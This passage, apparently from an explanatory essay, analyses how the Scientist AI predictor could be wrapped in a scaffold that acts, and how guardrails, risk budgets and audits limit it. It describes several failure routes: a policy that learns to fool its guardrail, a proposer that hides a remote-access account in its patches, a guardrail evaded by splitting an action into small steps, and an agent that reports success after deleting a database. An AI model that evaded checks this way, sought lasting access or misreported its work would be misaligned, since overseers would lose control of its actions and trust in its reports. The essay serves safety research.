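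The preferences are those of the people who wrote G and S, but the system's choice also depends on the list of candidates. If the list included three slightly different versions of deploying to all servers, the chance of choosing one of them would rise from 35% to 62%. Whatever generates the list could therefore make an option more likely to be chosen by including several versions of it.

### Predicting what an overseer would approve of

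In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which choose the action that a particular overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length. In a simplified yes-or-no form, the rule is:

choose the action a with the largest P(the overseer would approve of a, on reflection).

Suppose the overseer is the company's head of operations, and the predictor estimates a 15% chance that she would approve full deployment, 70% for the staged rollout, 85% for asking an engineer and 20% for doing nothing. The system asks an engineer because she is most likely to approve that option. She might prefer it because a big sale starts in an hour and she would want a person watching any change to the site. Neither the goal nor the harm event covers this, but the predictor can take it into account if the query's context mentions the sale.

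The wording of the query matters. If the company instead made "the head of operations approves" the goal G and maximised its probability, actions that misled or pressured her into approving would count as successes. Christiano's version avoids this because it concerns how she would judge the action as a proposal, before the action could have changed her mind.

However, the overseer's hypothetical judgements are hard to forecast. She will never think at length about most of the system's options, so there will be few records to check the forecasts against. Bengio and colleagues (2026) class people's thoughts and intentions as unobservable, so data can support a probability for them but can't establish them with certainty. The rule also reproduces the overseer's mistakes. If a patch has a flaw that she would miss even on reflection, even a perfect forecast of her approval won't reveal it.

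### A system's own actions are not evidence

Most of these formulas contain do(a), which stops the scaffold from treating its next action as evidence. The scaffold can still mistakenly treat its past actions as evidence. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. In their example, a fast-food chatbot keeps saying cheeseburgers are on the menu after a customer has corrected it, because it treats its own earlier statement as evidence about the menu.

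Their main example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. When the model observes the expert opening box 1, it should be certain that the prize is there:

P(prize | expert opens box 1) = 1.

Now a system that doesn't know where the prize is uses the model to choose, and opens box 1 itself. The correct forecast is

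P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

A model that treated the system's choice like the expert's would be certain of a prize whichever box the system opened.

In the website example, the error could enter through the scaffold's record of its past actions. Recall that 12% of faults are severe, that full deployment causes an outage in 30% of severe cases and 5% of mild ones, and that 80% of the engineers' full deployments took place during severe faults. Suppose the system itself deploys to all servers and no outage follows. That is weak evidence that the fault was mild:

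P(severe | do(deploy to all), no outage) = (0.12 × 0.70) / (0.12 × 0.70 + 0.88 × 0.95) ≈ 9%.

If the predictor mistook the log entry for an engineer's decision, it would start from 80% instead of 12%:

P(severe | engineer deployed to all, no outage) = (0.80 × 0.70) / (0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.95) ≈ 75%.

The system can learn from the effects of its deployment, but not from the fact that it chose to deploy, so the scaffold must also mark its own past actions with do().

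Ortega and colleagues also warn against choosing an action by assuming success and asking which action was taken. Suppose one of two components has failed, with equal probability. Engineers can see which one it is, so they restart it and succeed every time. Among the recorded successes, half are restarts of the first component, half are restarts of the second, and none began with a diagnostic test. A system that can't see which component has failed would copy this pattern and succeed half the time. Even if running the test first would give it a 90% chance of success, it would never run it, because the engineers never did. Comparing P(G | do(a)) for the three actions gives 50%, 50% and 90%, so the system would run the test first.

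The two kinds of query give the same answer when the context includes everything that influenced the engineers' decisions. For example, if the log always recorded how severe the fault was, an engineer's choice would provide no further evidence of its severity. Otherwise, the predictor needs information about what causes what. Ortega and colleagues show that ordinary supervised learning can train a model to treat actions either as observations or as interventions, depending on the error signals used.

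### Where the candidate actions come from

Every rule needs a list of candidates. Four might be enough for a website fault, but nobody could list every possible patch, let alone every drug. The proposer, which does not have to be trusted, supplies the list.

The hope is that checking a proposal is easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication, even if the answer came from a liar. In the Scientist AI, the neutral estimator checks proposals, and Fornasiere and colleagues compare it to a court that judges charges brought by the executive branch.

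A proposer can also make checking easier by giving reasons. Along with a patch, it might claim that the patch changes only the login page and that the payment system never uses the login page's code. The predictor can score each claim separately, as it does the Explainer's statements.

Unlike the multiplication example, forecasting harm has no simple test. Whether a patch will cause an outage depends on everything the patch might interact with. Checking a proposal can even be harder than making it. A programmer can write a few lines of deliberately obscure code in minutes that another programmer might need days to understand. The case for using an untrusted proposer is therefore strongest where a test or proof can settle the important claims, and weaker where the predictor has to rely on judgement.

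### From single actions to plans

Many goals take several steps, and planning ahead can beat every single action on the list. Suppose the system tries the staged rollout and asks an engineer only if that fails. If the engineer still has a 70% chance of success, the plan fixes the fault with probability

0.90 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 97%.

If asking the engineer still carries its 0.4% risk of an outage, the whole plan's risk is about 1.04%. The plan is more likely to fix the problem than deploying to all servers, with about an eighth of the risk.

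The 70% figure may be too high, though, because faults that remain after a rollout are probably harder to fix than average. The scaffold therefore has to query the predictor for the engineer's chance of success after a failed rollout. If that chance is 40%, the plan's total chance of success falls to 94%.

A plan that depends on what happens along the way is a policy, a rule π that gives the probability of each next action given the history so far. As *Math for AI safety* explains, once the policy is fixed, a model of the world assigns a probability to every possible sequence of actions and observations. That probability is a product over the steps:

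P(sequence) = Π π(aₜ | hₜ) × P(oₜ | hₜ, do(aₜ)),

where hₜ is the history before step t, aₜ the action and oₜ what the system then observes. To evaluate a plan, the scaffold adds up the probabilities of the sequences that reach the goal, and separately those that include harm.

To find a good plan, the scaffold can build a tree in which each action branches into its possible results and each result branches into the next actions. It then works backward from the endings to find the best first action. With four actions and three possible results per action, each step multiplies the number of endings by 12, so a five-step search has 248,832 endings and a ten-step search has about 62 billion.

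A scaffold could not query the predictor that many times for one decision, so it would have to explore only part of the tree. Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used, does this by sampling possible continuations, with more samples from promising branches. Bengio and colleagues mention it in the 2025 paper as a model for how extra computation could refine the predictor's answers, but they do not develop it into a planning method. Go has the advantage that its rules determine exactly what each move does to the board, whereas the website scaffold would depend on forecasts at every branch.

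Errors in those forecasts build up. Suppose a plan has ten steps that must all succeed, and the true chance of success at each is 95%. If the predictor outputs 97%, the scaffold will calculate a 74% chance that the whole plan works, when the true chance is 60%. Long plans can also lead to situations unlike anything in the training data, where the individual forecasts are likely to be worse. And a search through thousands of plans tends to select the ones the predictor overrates.

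The scaffold could reduce this problem by asking about the whole plan in a single query. This avoids multiplying ten separate errors, but the question is harder, and people would have no intermediate forecasts to inspect. Asking both ways would at least reveal inconsistencies between the answers. The scaffold could also carry out only the first step, record what happened and search again, so that observations replace forecasts as the plan proceeds. That works well for a staged rollout, which the company can stop halfway, but it is less useful when the first step is irreversible.

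The scaffold's code sets the depth of the search, so designers can limit it. This matters for safety as well as computing costs. Bengio and colleagues expect any AI plan for taking control from people to be complex and to unfold over a long time, so a limit of a few steps would make such a plan harder to find. It would also rule out many useful long-term projects.

### Bengio's plan for an agentic Scientist AI

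In early 2025, Bengio and colleagues wanted to avoid turning the Scientist AI into an agent. In a later interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio described an agent as the next stage of the programme after the guardrail. The host, Robert Wiblin, dates the recording to 16 April 2026 and presents the agentic design as new research.

The scaffold starts with a method close to the rules above. It queries the honest predictor for the probability that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and gets a policy by repeating the query for different actions. Wiblin noted that critics had raised this as a weakness, since anyone could turn the predictor into an agent by asking which action would achieve a goal. Bengio agreed that the design would do something like this. He did not specify whether the system should take the action with the highest probability or sample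 among several, but he later described the policy as giving probabilities of actions, which would fit the proportional rule.

The next step is to train the policy instead of relying only on questions asked at run time. Bengio worries mainly about a policy that is much more capable than its guardrail. If developers train the two separately, the policy could learn to propose actions that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe, just as people find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safety training. Records of the guardrail's past rejections would make this easier. Bengio called the fully adversarial case hopeless because no guardrail is perfect.

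His solution is to train the policy and the guardrail together, as one neural network that estimates how probable each action should be and how probable harm is. Developers would then control both, and could stop training from pushing the policy hard toward actions where the guardrail is uncertain. The network would also estimate how reliable its own predictions are, so the system could reject an action when the forecast of harm was too uncertain.

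Bengio said that the mathematics behind the predictor's safety argument would also apply to the agent. The agent would have an exponentially small probability of achieving a "challenging and harmful" goal, meaning one that a randomly initialised network could achieve only by extraordinary luck. Adding noise during training would help guarantee this. He excluded deliberate misuse from the claim, since someone could still remove the guardrail or give the agent a harmful goal.

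LawZero's July 2026 theory paper does not contain this result. It gives an exact rule for when the guardrail should withhold an answer, and requires every choice the scaffold makes to follow explicit criteria that people can audit. Those criteria may include the predictor's forecasts of harm, for example to choose the safer of two consistent answers. But the paper has no training objective for a policy and no theorem about policies. LawZero's later post, *The Case for Scientist AI*, also defers discussion of the role of explicit agency.

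It is not obvious that the predictor's theorem would extend to a policy. The argument for the predictor relies partly on consequence-invariant training, whereas a useful policy has to favour actions because of their consequences. Developers might get around this by defining an ideal policy from the Bayesian posterior, for example

π*(a) ∝ Pₙ(G and S | do(a)),

and training the network to match it. The target would then depend only on the prior, the data and the stated goals, and training would need no feedback from the agent's actions in the world.

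Even so, the numbers in the theorem could be very different for policies, because dangerous policies could be much more common among capable policies than dangerous predictors are among accurate predictors. Money, computing power and access to other systems help with many goals, so a policy that pursues its users' goals well may already have an incentive to acquire them. The safety condition S is supposed to exclude dangerous policies, but it depends heavily on the forecasts of harm. Training one network as both policy and guardrail removes the incentive for one network to exploit another, but the policy and the guardrail can still share mistakes. If the network misunderstands what an action does, it may overestimate the benefits and underestimate the harm at the same time.

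## Where in the assembled system does the agency lie?

The website-repair system forecasts, chooses and acts, but no single part does all three. Removing the parts one at a time shows what each contributes.

### Taking the loop apart

Suppose the scaffold picks the option with the highest chance of fixing the fault among those with at most a 2% chance of an outage. Three options meet that limit: the staged rollout, asking an engineer and doing nothing. Without a goal statement, the scaffold would have no basis for ranking them, and picking one at random would fix the fault 55% of the time instead of 90%.

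Removing the goal still leaves some preference in the system, because the limit steers it away from outages. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that this is true of guardrails in general. They call the predictor behind its guardrail "intentionally consequence-sensitive" and attribute the sensitivity to the scaffold, whose safety criterion people wrote.

Without a decision rule, the scaffold would only display its forecasts, and a person would choose. Without access to the deployment tools, it could choose, but a person would have to type the command. Either change makes the system an adviser, and how much agency that removes depends on how the person uses its advice. A program that rates chess moves is only a classifier, but someone who always plays its top-rated move turns it into a chess player. Similarly, an engineer who always approves the website system's top option turns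 it back into an agent.

Tools that gather information are a harder case. Bengio and colleagues would allow a tool call only if it reduces the error in the current forecast, its result is added to the query as context, and the call does not train the predictor to influence the world through its tool use. A database lookup easily meets these conditions. Running the patch on a test copy of the site would also meet them, unless the copy was still connected to the real mailing list and the test emailed every customer.

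The proposer determines which actions the system can consider. A fixed list of four options limits the system to those four, while an inventive proposer could lead it to actions that nobody at the company had thought of, even with the same goal and the same rule.

Memory and repetition make the system persistent. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that goal-directedness requires a persistent state, because a system has to keep track of what it is pursuing. The predictor has no such state, but the scaffold supplies one, with the goal in a configuration file and the history in a log. Three rounds might go like this:

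1. The scaffold starts the staged rollout, which has a 90% chance of a fix. The errors continue.
2. The log now records the failed rollout. With that in the context, the predictor gives 5% for a second rollout and 40% for asking an engineer. The scaffold messages the engineer, who does not answer for an hour.
3. With both setbacks in the context, the predictor gives 3% for messaging the engineer again and 60% for phoning the manager on call. The scaffold phones the manager.

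Each forecast came from a predictor that had no memory of the earlier rounds and no stake in the website, but the system as a whole kept pursuing the same aim after two setbacks.

If the scaffold lost its log, it might repeat the rollout indefinitely. But it might also recover some of the history by checking which software version each server was running, so its surroundings can partly replace the log. Stopping the scaffold after one round doesn't guarantee that it pursues its goal only briefly, because it could choose the whole sequence of actions in advance as a branching plan.

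The agency therefore comes from how the parts are connected. The 2026 paper's example of an agentic system includes an untrusted agentic model, but the three rounds above could use a fixed list of options instead.

### Can people audit the part that chooses?

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues respond by requiring every selection outside the predictor to follow explicit, audited criteria. This covers decisions to release or withhold an answer, tie-breaks between forecasts, and any other choice among candidate outputs. The criteria they accept include forecasts of harm, fit to the fixed dataset, and results on fixed test suites.

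The website's decision rule fits on one line, and an auditor could check it in a minute. If the company replaced "the fault gets fixed" with "the company's profits double within three years", the rule would be just as short and easy to understand, but nobody could tell from reading it whether the system would cut prices, lobby a regulator or sabotage a competitor. The complexity is in the proposer's plans and the predictor's forecasts. Similarly, a chess program's complete criterion can be "play the move with the highest forecast chance of winning", but nobody could tell from that alone why the program gave up its queen.

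A few auditable lines of code can therefore specify a goal that the system pursues in ways nobody can follow. Auditing those lines is still useful. It can establish that the scaffold's code contains no second goal, and it shows the people in charge exactly what to edit if they want to change the goal. They can also choose goals that the system is less likely to pursue in surprising ways, such as returning the error rate to normal within two hours.

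Auditing the pursuit is hard mostly because of the number of forecasts. If the scaffold makes one decision a minute and requests two forecasts for each of 50 candidates, it produces 144,000 forecasts a day. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need 400 hours to read them. The auditor would have to sample the log or use software, most obviously the predictor itself. For example, the scaffold could query it about whether a plan would make the system harder to switch off. The audit would then be only as reliable as the predictor, and a person would still have to decide what to ask.

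The requirement is also incomplete for scaffolds that pursue goals, because none of the criteria Bengio and colleagues list is a user's goal, such as repairing a website. In a footnote, they describe the requirement as sufficient for the paper's analysis, and they do not define what an audit must establish.

### Questions that bring in an agent

Agency can enter through the wording of a query even if the code contains no goal. Suppose the scaffold repeatedly asks the predictor which command an expert website administrator would type next, and runs the most probable answer. Experts usually want the site to work, so the commands will tend to repair faults even though the code doesn't mention them. The commands will also serve anything else an expert might want, such as covering up an earlier mistake.

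A predictor that outputs only probabilities can still be used to imitate human goals. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues explain how to recover a language model from a good enough predictor by asking, for each possible next token, how probable it is that the text continues with it. They offer this as evidence that their design loses none of a language model's expressive power. It also means that anyone who can query the predictor without restriction could rebuild a language model, including the human goals it imitates.

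*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed analysis of such queries, focusing on language models. It treats a language model as a predictor of what a "camera" pointed at the world would record, where the camera is the process that collects text from the internet. It calls a model purely predictive if the model chooses each output only for its accuracy. Hubinger and colleagues argue that such a model would never try to turn the world into a supercomputer for making better predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would do that.

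The danger then depends on whom the model is predicting, and the user may not know. Suppose a scaffold has the model predict the commands of the best administrator of 2030. The model assigns a 30% chance that this administrator will be an AI, and a 10% chance that such an AI would have harmful aims. If the scaffold samples commands in proportion to their probability, about 3% of them will imitate a harmful AI. If it samples 50 commands independently, the chance that at least one imitates a harmful AI is 78%, even if every forecast behind them is honest and accurate.

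Hubinger and colleagues mainly recommend choosing the conditions carefully, so that the model predicts humans rather than malign AIs. If the model reasons in several steps, each step is a prediction of some reasoner and needs the same care. In 2023 they considered this the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models, though they described some of the risks as potentially fatal.

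They were more wary of using a predictor to plan directly. If the predictor only forecasts what cameras will show, a planner that seeks happy people may pick an action that only makes people look happy on camera. The Scientist AI is supposed to avoid this problem by forecasting whether statements are true, which makes direct planning more attractive and imitation less necessary.

LawZero therefore proposes to restrict the imitation. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest two constraints on a public interface to prevent misuse. Users could query the system only in "fact mode", the syntax reserved for facts, and they could not ask about the behaviour of agents. Fact mode alone would not be enough because a factual question can also be about an agent, such as what, factually, an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make LSD. Another instance of the Scientist AI would filter out such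 queries, along with others likely to cause significant harm. Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that these constraints may suffice, but they report no test.

The same ban would be hard to apply inside the website scaffold, because the predictor can't forecast whether asking an engineer will fix the fault without forecasting what the engineer will do. A decision rule based on an overseer's approval depends entirely on questions about a person's judgement. The ban also doesn't cover questions that mention no agent, such as "Would this command fix the fault?", which a scaffold can ask about one command after another. People can at least read the goal in that question, whereas nobody has a list of the imaginary expert's goals.

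### A proposer with its own aims

An untrusted proposer can pursue its own aims in ways that the goal and the harm event don't rule out. Suppose the proposer is a language model that has picked up a tendency to secure lasting access to the servers. It submits three patches. Each would probably fix the fault and is unlikely to cause an outage, but each also opens a remote-access account. The decision rule picks the best patch by the company's criteria, and any patch it picks will open the account.

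Every forecast in this example could be correct. The predictor was there to check the proposals, but the scaffold's queries covered only fixes and outages, not accounts. A trustworthy predictor can expose an untrustworthy proposer only if some query covers the outcome its proposals are aimed at.

### Other ways for agency to emerge

The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues examines several less obvious routes to agency. For example, asking for a plan can bring back some of the problems of reward-seeking agents even when there is no reward, because sampling plans that are likely to succeed resembles maximising a reward. If a goal is hard to reach safely, the search may favour plans that exploit loopholes in the safety condition.

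Contradictory questions open another route. A conditional probability is a ratio:

P(y | x) = P(x and y) / P(x).

If the context x is impossible, this becomes 0/0, and there is no correct answer to train toward. A hidden process in the network could then choose the answer for its effects without any penalty. Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that rejects queries whose context is impossible or extremely improbable. A long-running scaffold might produce such a query by accident, for example if its log recorded the same server as both patched and unpatched at 10:00.

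A hidden agent might also reconstruct a memory by inferring its situation from details in the query. Bengio and colleagues suggest leaving out any reference to the AI. That is difficult for the website system, because its log has to record what the system has already done. Alternatively, they suggest stating in the query that the predictor's answer will have no effect on the world. A scaffold could still query the predictor about what the patch would do under that assumption.

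They also consider theories with a hidden agenda, meaning explanations of the data that contain extra instructions serving some goal. The prior gives these theories low probability because each additional bit of description halves it. Ten bits of instructions divide the prior probability by 1,024, and elaborate goals would probably need many more. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues add that if the evidence did point to a harmful agent, a correct posterior would predict the harm that agent would do, and the guardrail would block more. These arguments apply to the ideal posterior, and a trained network can deviate from it.

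### Two formal tests

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water well, but it is not an agent because it would not adjust to a wider pipe.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way on ice 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 90% and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

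0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 30%. Now the experimenters put the cheese on the left 90% of the time. A mouse that has learned about the change will go left, which is evidence that it was going right for the sake of the cheese.

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on where one draws its boundary. If someone changes a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat works as before, so it fails the test. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because a policy with fixed weights no longer adapts.

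Suppose the website's company installs new traffic software, after which a staged rollout has a 6% chance of causing an outage and full deployment has only a 1% chance. If the context includes a maintenance note about this, the forecasts change and the scaffold switches to full deployment. The system as a whole then passes the test without retraining, because it adapts through the context. If nobody records the change, the system keeps choosing the staged rollout.

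Neither of the system's main parts passes the test alone. Given the same eight forecasts, the decision rule makes the same choice whatever has happened to the servers. The predictor's forecasts do change with the servers, but to pass the test they would have to change when their own consequences change. Suppose an engineer changes the scaffold so that it chooses the option with the lowest forecast chance of a fix. A predictor trying to get the site repaired would now give the lowest number to the option most likely to fix it. An honest predictor would give the same numbers as before, because the change does not alter what a rollout would do. Consequence-invariant training is meant to keep this true even if the test includes the training process. It is less clear whether the predictor fails the test when its forecasts affect whether they come true.

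*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a graded measure of how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular utility function. To allow for imperfect agents, the measure considers every level of success the system could attain and, for each level, the most random behaviour that achieves it. The score comes from whichever of these behaviours best predicts what the system does.

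Applied to the scaffold's choice of a staged rollout from the original four options, the method gives:

| Assumed aim | Best predicted chance of choosing the rollout |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 25% |
| Avoid outages | 29% |
| Fix the fault | 38% |
| Fix the fault, with an outage ten times as bad as a fix is good | 100% |

The last aim predicts the choice perfectly, so by this measure the system is strongly directed towards it. But goals that weigh an outage the same as one fix, or as 30, would predict the rollout equally well. *Math for AI safety* notes more generally that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. People can read the website system's goal in its code, but they can't do that for an untrusted proposer, so behavioural measures matter more there.

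A script that always started a staged rollout would get the same scores as the full system on this one decision. The adaptation test would distinguish them, because the script would keep starting rollouts after the traffic software changed.

### Is a predictor already an agent?

Some theories describe agents as predictors, which casts doubt on any clean separation between prediction and agency. *Math for AI safety* explains one such theory, active inference, which comes from neuroscience. In this theory, an agent tries to keep its surprise low, where the surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability. It can do this by revising its beliefs to fit the world or by acting to make the world fit its goals. For example, a person whose goal is a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat to reduce that surprise.

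*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines prediction and action differently, by having agents predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. It builds on AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideally intelligent agent. An agent that predicts its own actions has to treat itself as an uncertain part of the world. When it meets others running similar algorithms, it can reason about their choices too, which makes new forms of cooperation possible.

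The work of Meulemans and colleagues suggests an argument that prediction and agency are inseparable, though they do not claim this themselves. The Scientist AI's predictor also has to model a world that contains its own answers, and Bengio and colleagues cite the Meulemans paper on this difficulty. A predictor that models how its answers change the world already has much of the information it would need to steer that world.

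Knowledge still needs a goal to direct it, and both theories add the goal separately. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues are reinforcement learners, so they have rewards as well as predictions. Active inference uses a goal distribution g, which gives high probability to the observations the agent is supposed to bring about. Suppose g gives "fixed" a probability of 99%. The expected surprise is then 0.35 bits for deploying to all servers, 0.68 for the staged rollout, 2.0 for asking an engineer and 6.3 for doing nothing, so an agent minimising it would deploy to all servers. If g gives "fixed" 50% instead and the forecasts stay the same, all four options score exactly 1 bit and the agent has no preference among them.

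Using the agent's own forecasts as the goal distribution g would not make the agent neutral, because minimising surprise would then send it to the most predictable place, such as a dark, quiet room. The full theory counters this by also rewarding actions that are expected to provide information. The Scientist AI's predictor is supposed to have neither a goal distribution nor a reward for information. Fornasiere and colleagues write that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the predictor averages over them and has no drive to run an experiment to decide between them. A scaffold could easily add such a drive by choosing the action expected to provide the most information, but the drive would then be in the scaffold's code.

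The claim that agency depends on prediction has stronger support. *Math for AI safety* presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that choose nearly as well as possible across a wide range of changes to their environment. Under certain conditions, an approximate causal model of the environment can be reconstructed from any such agent's choices. Robust agency therefore requires something like a predictor, but the theorem does not show that prediction requires agency.

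A practical version of the objection remains, because a predictor's accuracy on a hard question depends on choosing well what to work out, which statements to evaluate and which databases to search. Bengio and colleagues want to judge any trained component that selects tool calls by how well it improves the fit to the training target, not by its effect on the world. Improving that fit is still a goal, although a narrow one. A component that can only choose which stored documents to read has little opportunity to pursue the goal in harmful ways. But if it can run tests on live servers, it could also make its forecasts more accurate by shutting down whatever is hard to predict.

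## How does a forecast of harm limit what the system may do?

The guardrail for the faulty website has so far been a cap that blocks any action with a forecast chance of an outage above 2%. The cap is unhelpful when harm is already likely. If an approaching storm gave the data centre a 40% chance of going down, every option would exceed the cap, including doing nothing. Bengio and colleagues (2026) instead define a guardrail that measures how much an output adds to the risk.

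### The rise in log-odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 1% has log-odds of about −4.60. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds.

Before releasing an output, the scaffold asks the predictor for the probability of the harm event H in two cases, one where it releases the output and one where it withholds it. The guardrail compares the two:

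rise = logit Q(H | c, do(release)) − logit Q(H | c, do(withhold)),

where c is the context, which can include a history of earlier queries. If the rise reaches a threshold α, which people set, the guardrail blocks the output.

For an agent, the output is an action. If withholding it means doing nothing, which carries a 0.5% chance of an outage (log-odds of −5.29), the website example gives:

| Option | Chance of an outage | Log-odds | Rise | At α = 1 |
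|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy to all servers | 8% | −2.44 | 2.85 | Blocked |
| Staged rollout | 1% | −4.60 | 0.70 | Passes |
| Ask an engineer | 0.4% | −5.52 | None | Passes |

With this baseline, α = 1 is equivalent to a cap of about 1.35%. During the storm, the same α would let an action raise the chance of an outage from 40% to almost 64%. It would also block an action that raised the chance of some harm from one in a billion to three in a billion. The paper's formula avoids blocking such tiny increases if designers choose a suitable floor, because it treats all probabilities below the floor as equal. For likely harms, designers could keep an ordinary cap alongside α.

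LawZero illustrates the rule with a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns the symbol "noprediction" instead. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, the rise in the log-odds of harm would be about 3.7. LawZero also wants to use the predictor to judge the actions, responses and history of other developers' AI systems, and to block the harmful ones.

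The rule depends on two forecasts, and an error in either can make it fail. Suppose the predictor correctly gives full deployment an 8% chance of harm but wrongly gives doing nothing a 4% chance. The rise then falls to 0.74, and the rule allows full deployment. Overestimating the danger of inaction can therefore be as harmful as underestimating the danger of an action, so α needs a margin for both errors.

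### Small rises over a long run

Suppose the system takes ten actions, each of which removes one of the site's safeguards and raises the log-odds of an outage by 0.70. At α = 1 the guardrail allows all ten, because it compares each action with stopping at that point, when the earlier safeguards are already gone. The chance of an outage rises from 0.5% to 14% after five actions and 84% after ten.

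A scaffold could also get a blocked action through by splitting it up. It could deploy the patch in ten steps, each covering a different tenth of the servers, without waiting to see the results. If each step raised the log-odds by 0.285, all ten would pass, and the total risk would be 8%, the same as for deploying to all the servers at once.

But ten rises of 0.70 don't always lead to 84%. If the ten actions were separate staged rollouts, each with an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one outage would be 9.6%, compared with 4.9% if the system did nothing all ten times. The total rise would then be 0.72, barely more than for a single rollout. The total depends on how the risks combine, so it can't be calculated from the individual rises alone.

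Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit for the whole run, called A_safe, which their theorem on dangerous predictors also uses. It caps the difference in the log-odds of harm between running the guarded system throughout and abstaining every time. If A_safe were 2, the system could raise the chance of an outage over the run from 0.5% to about 3.6%.

A risk budget can connect the two limits by dividing A_safe among the actions. If the rises add up, as they do when each action removes a safeguard, the company could allow 0.2 for each action in a run of ten. That would block the staged rollout. A running total would be more flexible, allowing two rollouts, which use 1.4 of the budget, and blocking a third. However, early actions could use up the budget before a more valuable one was proposed. The company could reset the budget every night, but that is safe only if each day's risk ends that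 day, which is not the case when a removed safeguard is still missing the next day.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that, even with an ideal predictor, whoever deploys the system has to establish the link between the two limits for their own harm event and their own way of running the system. They leave resets, running totals and changing thresholds to future work. This is a large gap, because much of the work of showing that an agent is safe is working out how risks combine over a long run.

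Other researchers have designed guardrails that assess risk over a whole run. *DreamGuard* (2026) predicts how an agent's situation will develop and gives each proposed action two scores, one for immediate danger and one for the risk accumulated over the run. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) combines the scores of all the steps into one score for the run, then uses past human-audited runs to set a threshold for accepting new ones. The paper also proves that controlling the risk visible in an agent's final answer does not control the risk of the run, unless the final answer's score captures earlier failures. For example, the final message "the fault is fixed" could be true even though the agent deleted a customer database along the way. Calibration on audited runs suits common failures like this one better than catastrophes, which have few or no past examples.

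### What happens after a block?

When the guardrail blocks an action, the scaffold can try the next candidate, but whether this helps depends on the task. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risk, separates tasks that have at least one safe path from tasks where every way of doing what the user asked brings about the risk. "Fix the fault" has a safe path, the staged rollout. "Deploy the patch to all servers in the next five minutes" may not have one, in which case the agent should step in instead of complying. When no candidate is safe, the scaffold can't always determine whether the task has no safe path or the list of candidates left it out.

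If no candidate passes, the system uses its default. The rule in the 2026 paper assumes that withholding is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues note that the threshold needs a separate analysis when withholding is itself risky, and that an agent needs a conservative default action or policy.

A bad default makes the guardrail lenient, because the guardrail compares each action's risk with the default's. Suppose the fault turns out to be severe, and the default is to do nothing, which leaves a 60% chance of the site going down. Deploying to all servers would reduce this to 30%, so the guardrail allows it. But it would also allow an action with a 70% chance of causing an outage, because the rise over doing nothing is only 0.44. If the default were instead to ask an engineer, which would leave a 5% chance of an outage, full deployment would have a rise of 2.1 and the other action a rise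 of 3.8, so the guardrail would block both.

Asking an engineer is a good default only if one is available. At three in the morning, the system may need a fallback that works without people, such as restoring the previous version of the software. The right default can also change partway through a plan. Doing nothing before a rollout begins leaves the old version on every server, but doing nothing halfway through leaves two versions running side by side, which could be worse than finishing or going back.

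Withholding an answer can also reveal it. If the scaffold would release a 1% forecast for steps that don't produce the toxin but withholds the 55% forecast, a user who gets "noprediction" learns that the steps probably work. To prevent this, the scaffold would have to withhold every answer on the subject, including the ones a toxicologist needs.

### The most alarming theory that is still plausible

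A posterior forecast is an average over many theories of how the world works, and an average can hide a small chance that something is very dangerous. The predictor's 1% for the staged rollout might come from three theories:

| Theory | Weight | Chance of an outage |
|---|---|---|
| The patch works as intended | 90% | 0.4% |
| The patch slows the servers | 9% | 1% |
| The patch corrupts the database | 1% | 55% |

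Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, proposed a more cautious estimate. They imagine a committee of equally wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A vote can underestimate the harm if the correct member is in the minority, so they use the forecast of the most worried member, which is always at least as high as the correct member's.

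Since theories are not equally plausible, the first method multiplies each theory's weight by its forecast of harm and selects the theory with the largest product. In the table, the database theory has the largest product, at 0.0055, compared with 0.0036 and 0.0009 for the others. The guardrail would then use that theory's forecast of 55% as its estimate of harm and block the rollout.

This method comes with a guarantee under several assumptions. The true theory must be among those considered and have a prior probability above zero. No two theories may make exactly the same predictions, and the observations must be independent samples from an unchanging process. With enough data, the true theory then has more weight than any other. Write w* and h* for its weight and its forecast of harm, and w and h for those of the selected theory. Then

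w* × h ≥ w × h ≥ w* × h*.

The first step holds because the true theory has the most weight, and the second because the selected theory has the largest product. Dividing by w* gives h ≥ h*, so the estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The theorem does not establish how much data is enough.

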